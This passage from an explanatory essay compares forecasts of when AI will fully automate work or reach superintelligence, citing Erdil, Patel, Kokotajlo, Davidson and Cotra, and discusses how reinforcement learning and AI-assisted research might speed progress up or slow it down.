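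The method does not lead Erdil to forecast full automation very soon. In the debate on Patel's podcast in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that better software could produce ten years of progress in a few months if computing power and human data stayed fixed.

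The podcaster Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models' weakness at basic learning holds them back. The forecast therefore relies more on future improvement in AI research than on what today's models can do in an office.

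The 2030 and 2040 forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Full automation includes plumbing and nursing, and superintelligence could arrive before robots can do either. Forecasters also change their minds. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil once didn't expect US economic growth to exceed 5% a year until around 2055 to 2060. Full automation would presumably bring growth at least that fast, so the 2040 median seems to be at least fifteen years earlier than his previous view implied.

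### What could change the pace?

Some of the recent speed-up may be hard to repeat. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of it to reinforcement learning, which allowed faster progress for the same research effort. Expanding a new method takes little extra compute while its share of the total is small. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training compute, a company can do ten times as much with 9% more total compute. Once it uses half, doing ten times as much requires 5.5 times the total, and companies can't keep making increases that large for long.

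Work that software can't check could also slow progress, because reinforcement learning is much less suited to it. AI could then keep improving just as fast on checkable tasks while the share of a typical job it can do barely increases.

The main reason to expect acceleration is that AI now helps with AI research. Davidson argues that if this help has already doubled the pace of progress without a matching rise in computing power, then a shortage of computing power does not make extra research labour nearly useless. Such a shortage could still become a problem later, and some new algorithms may only work in larger models. The argument also depends on METR's estimate of the speed-up, and would be much weaker if the true figure were 1.3 times, which METR would not find surprising.

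Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better AI, which speeds up research again. A one-off doubling would have much milder effects. Two years would then produce four years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubled again each year, the same two years would produce six years' worth, and the next two would produce 24. Only one change of pace has been measured at Anthropic so far, and it fits both patterns because each begins with one doubling.
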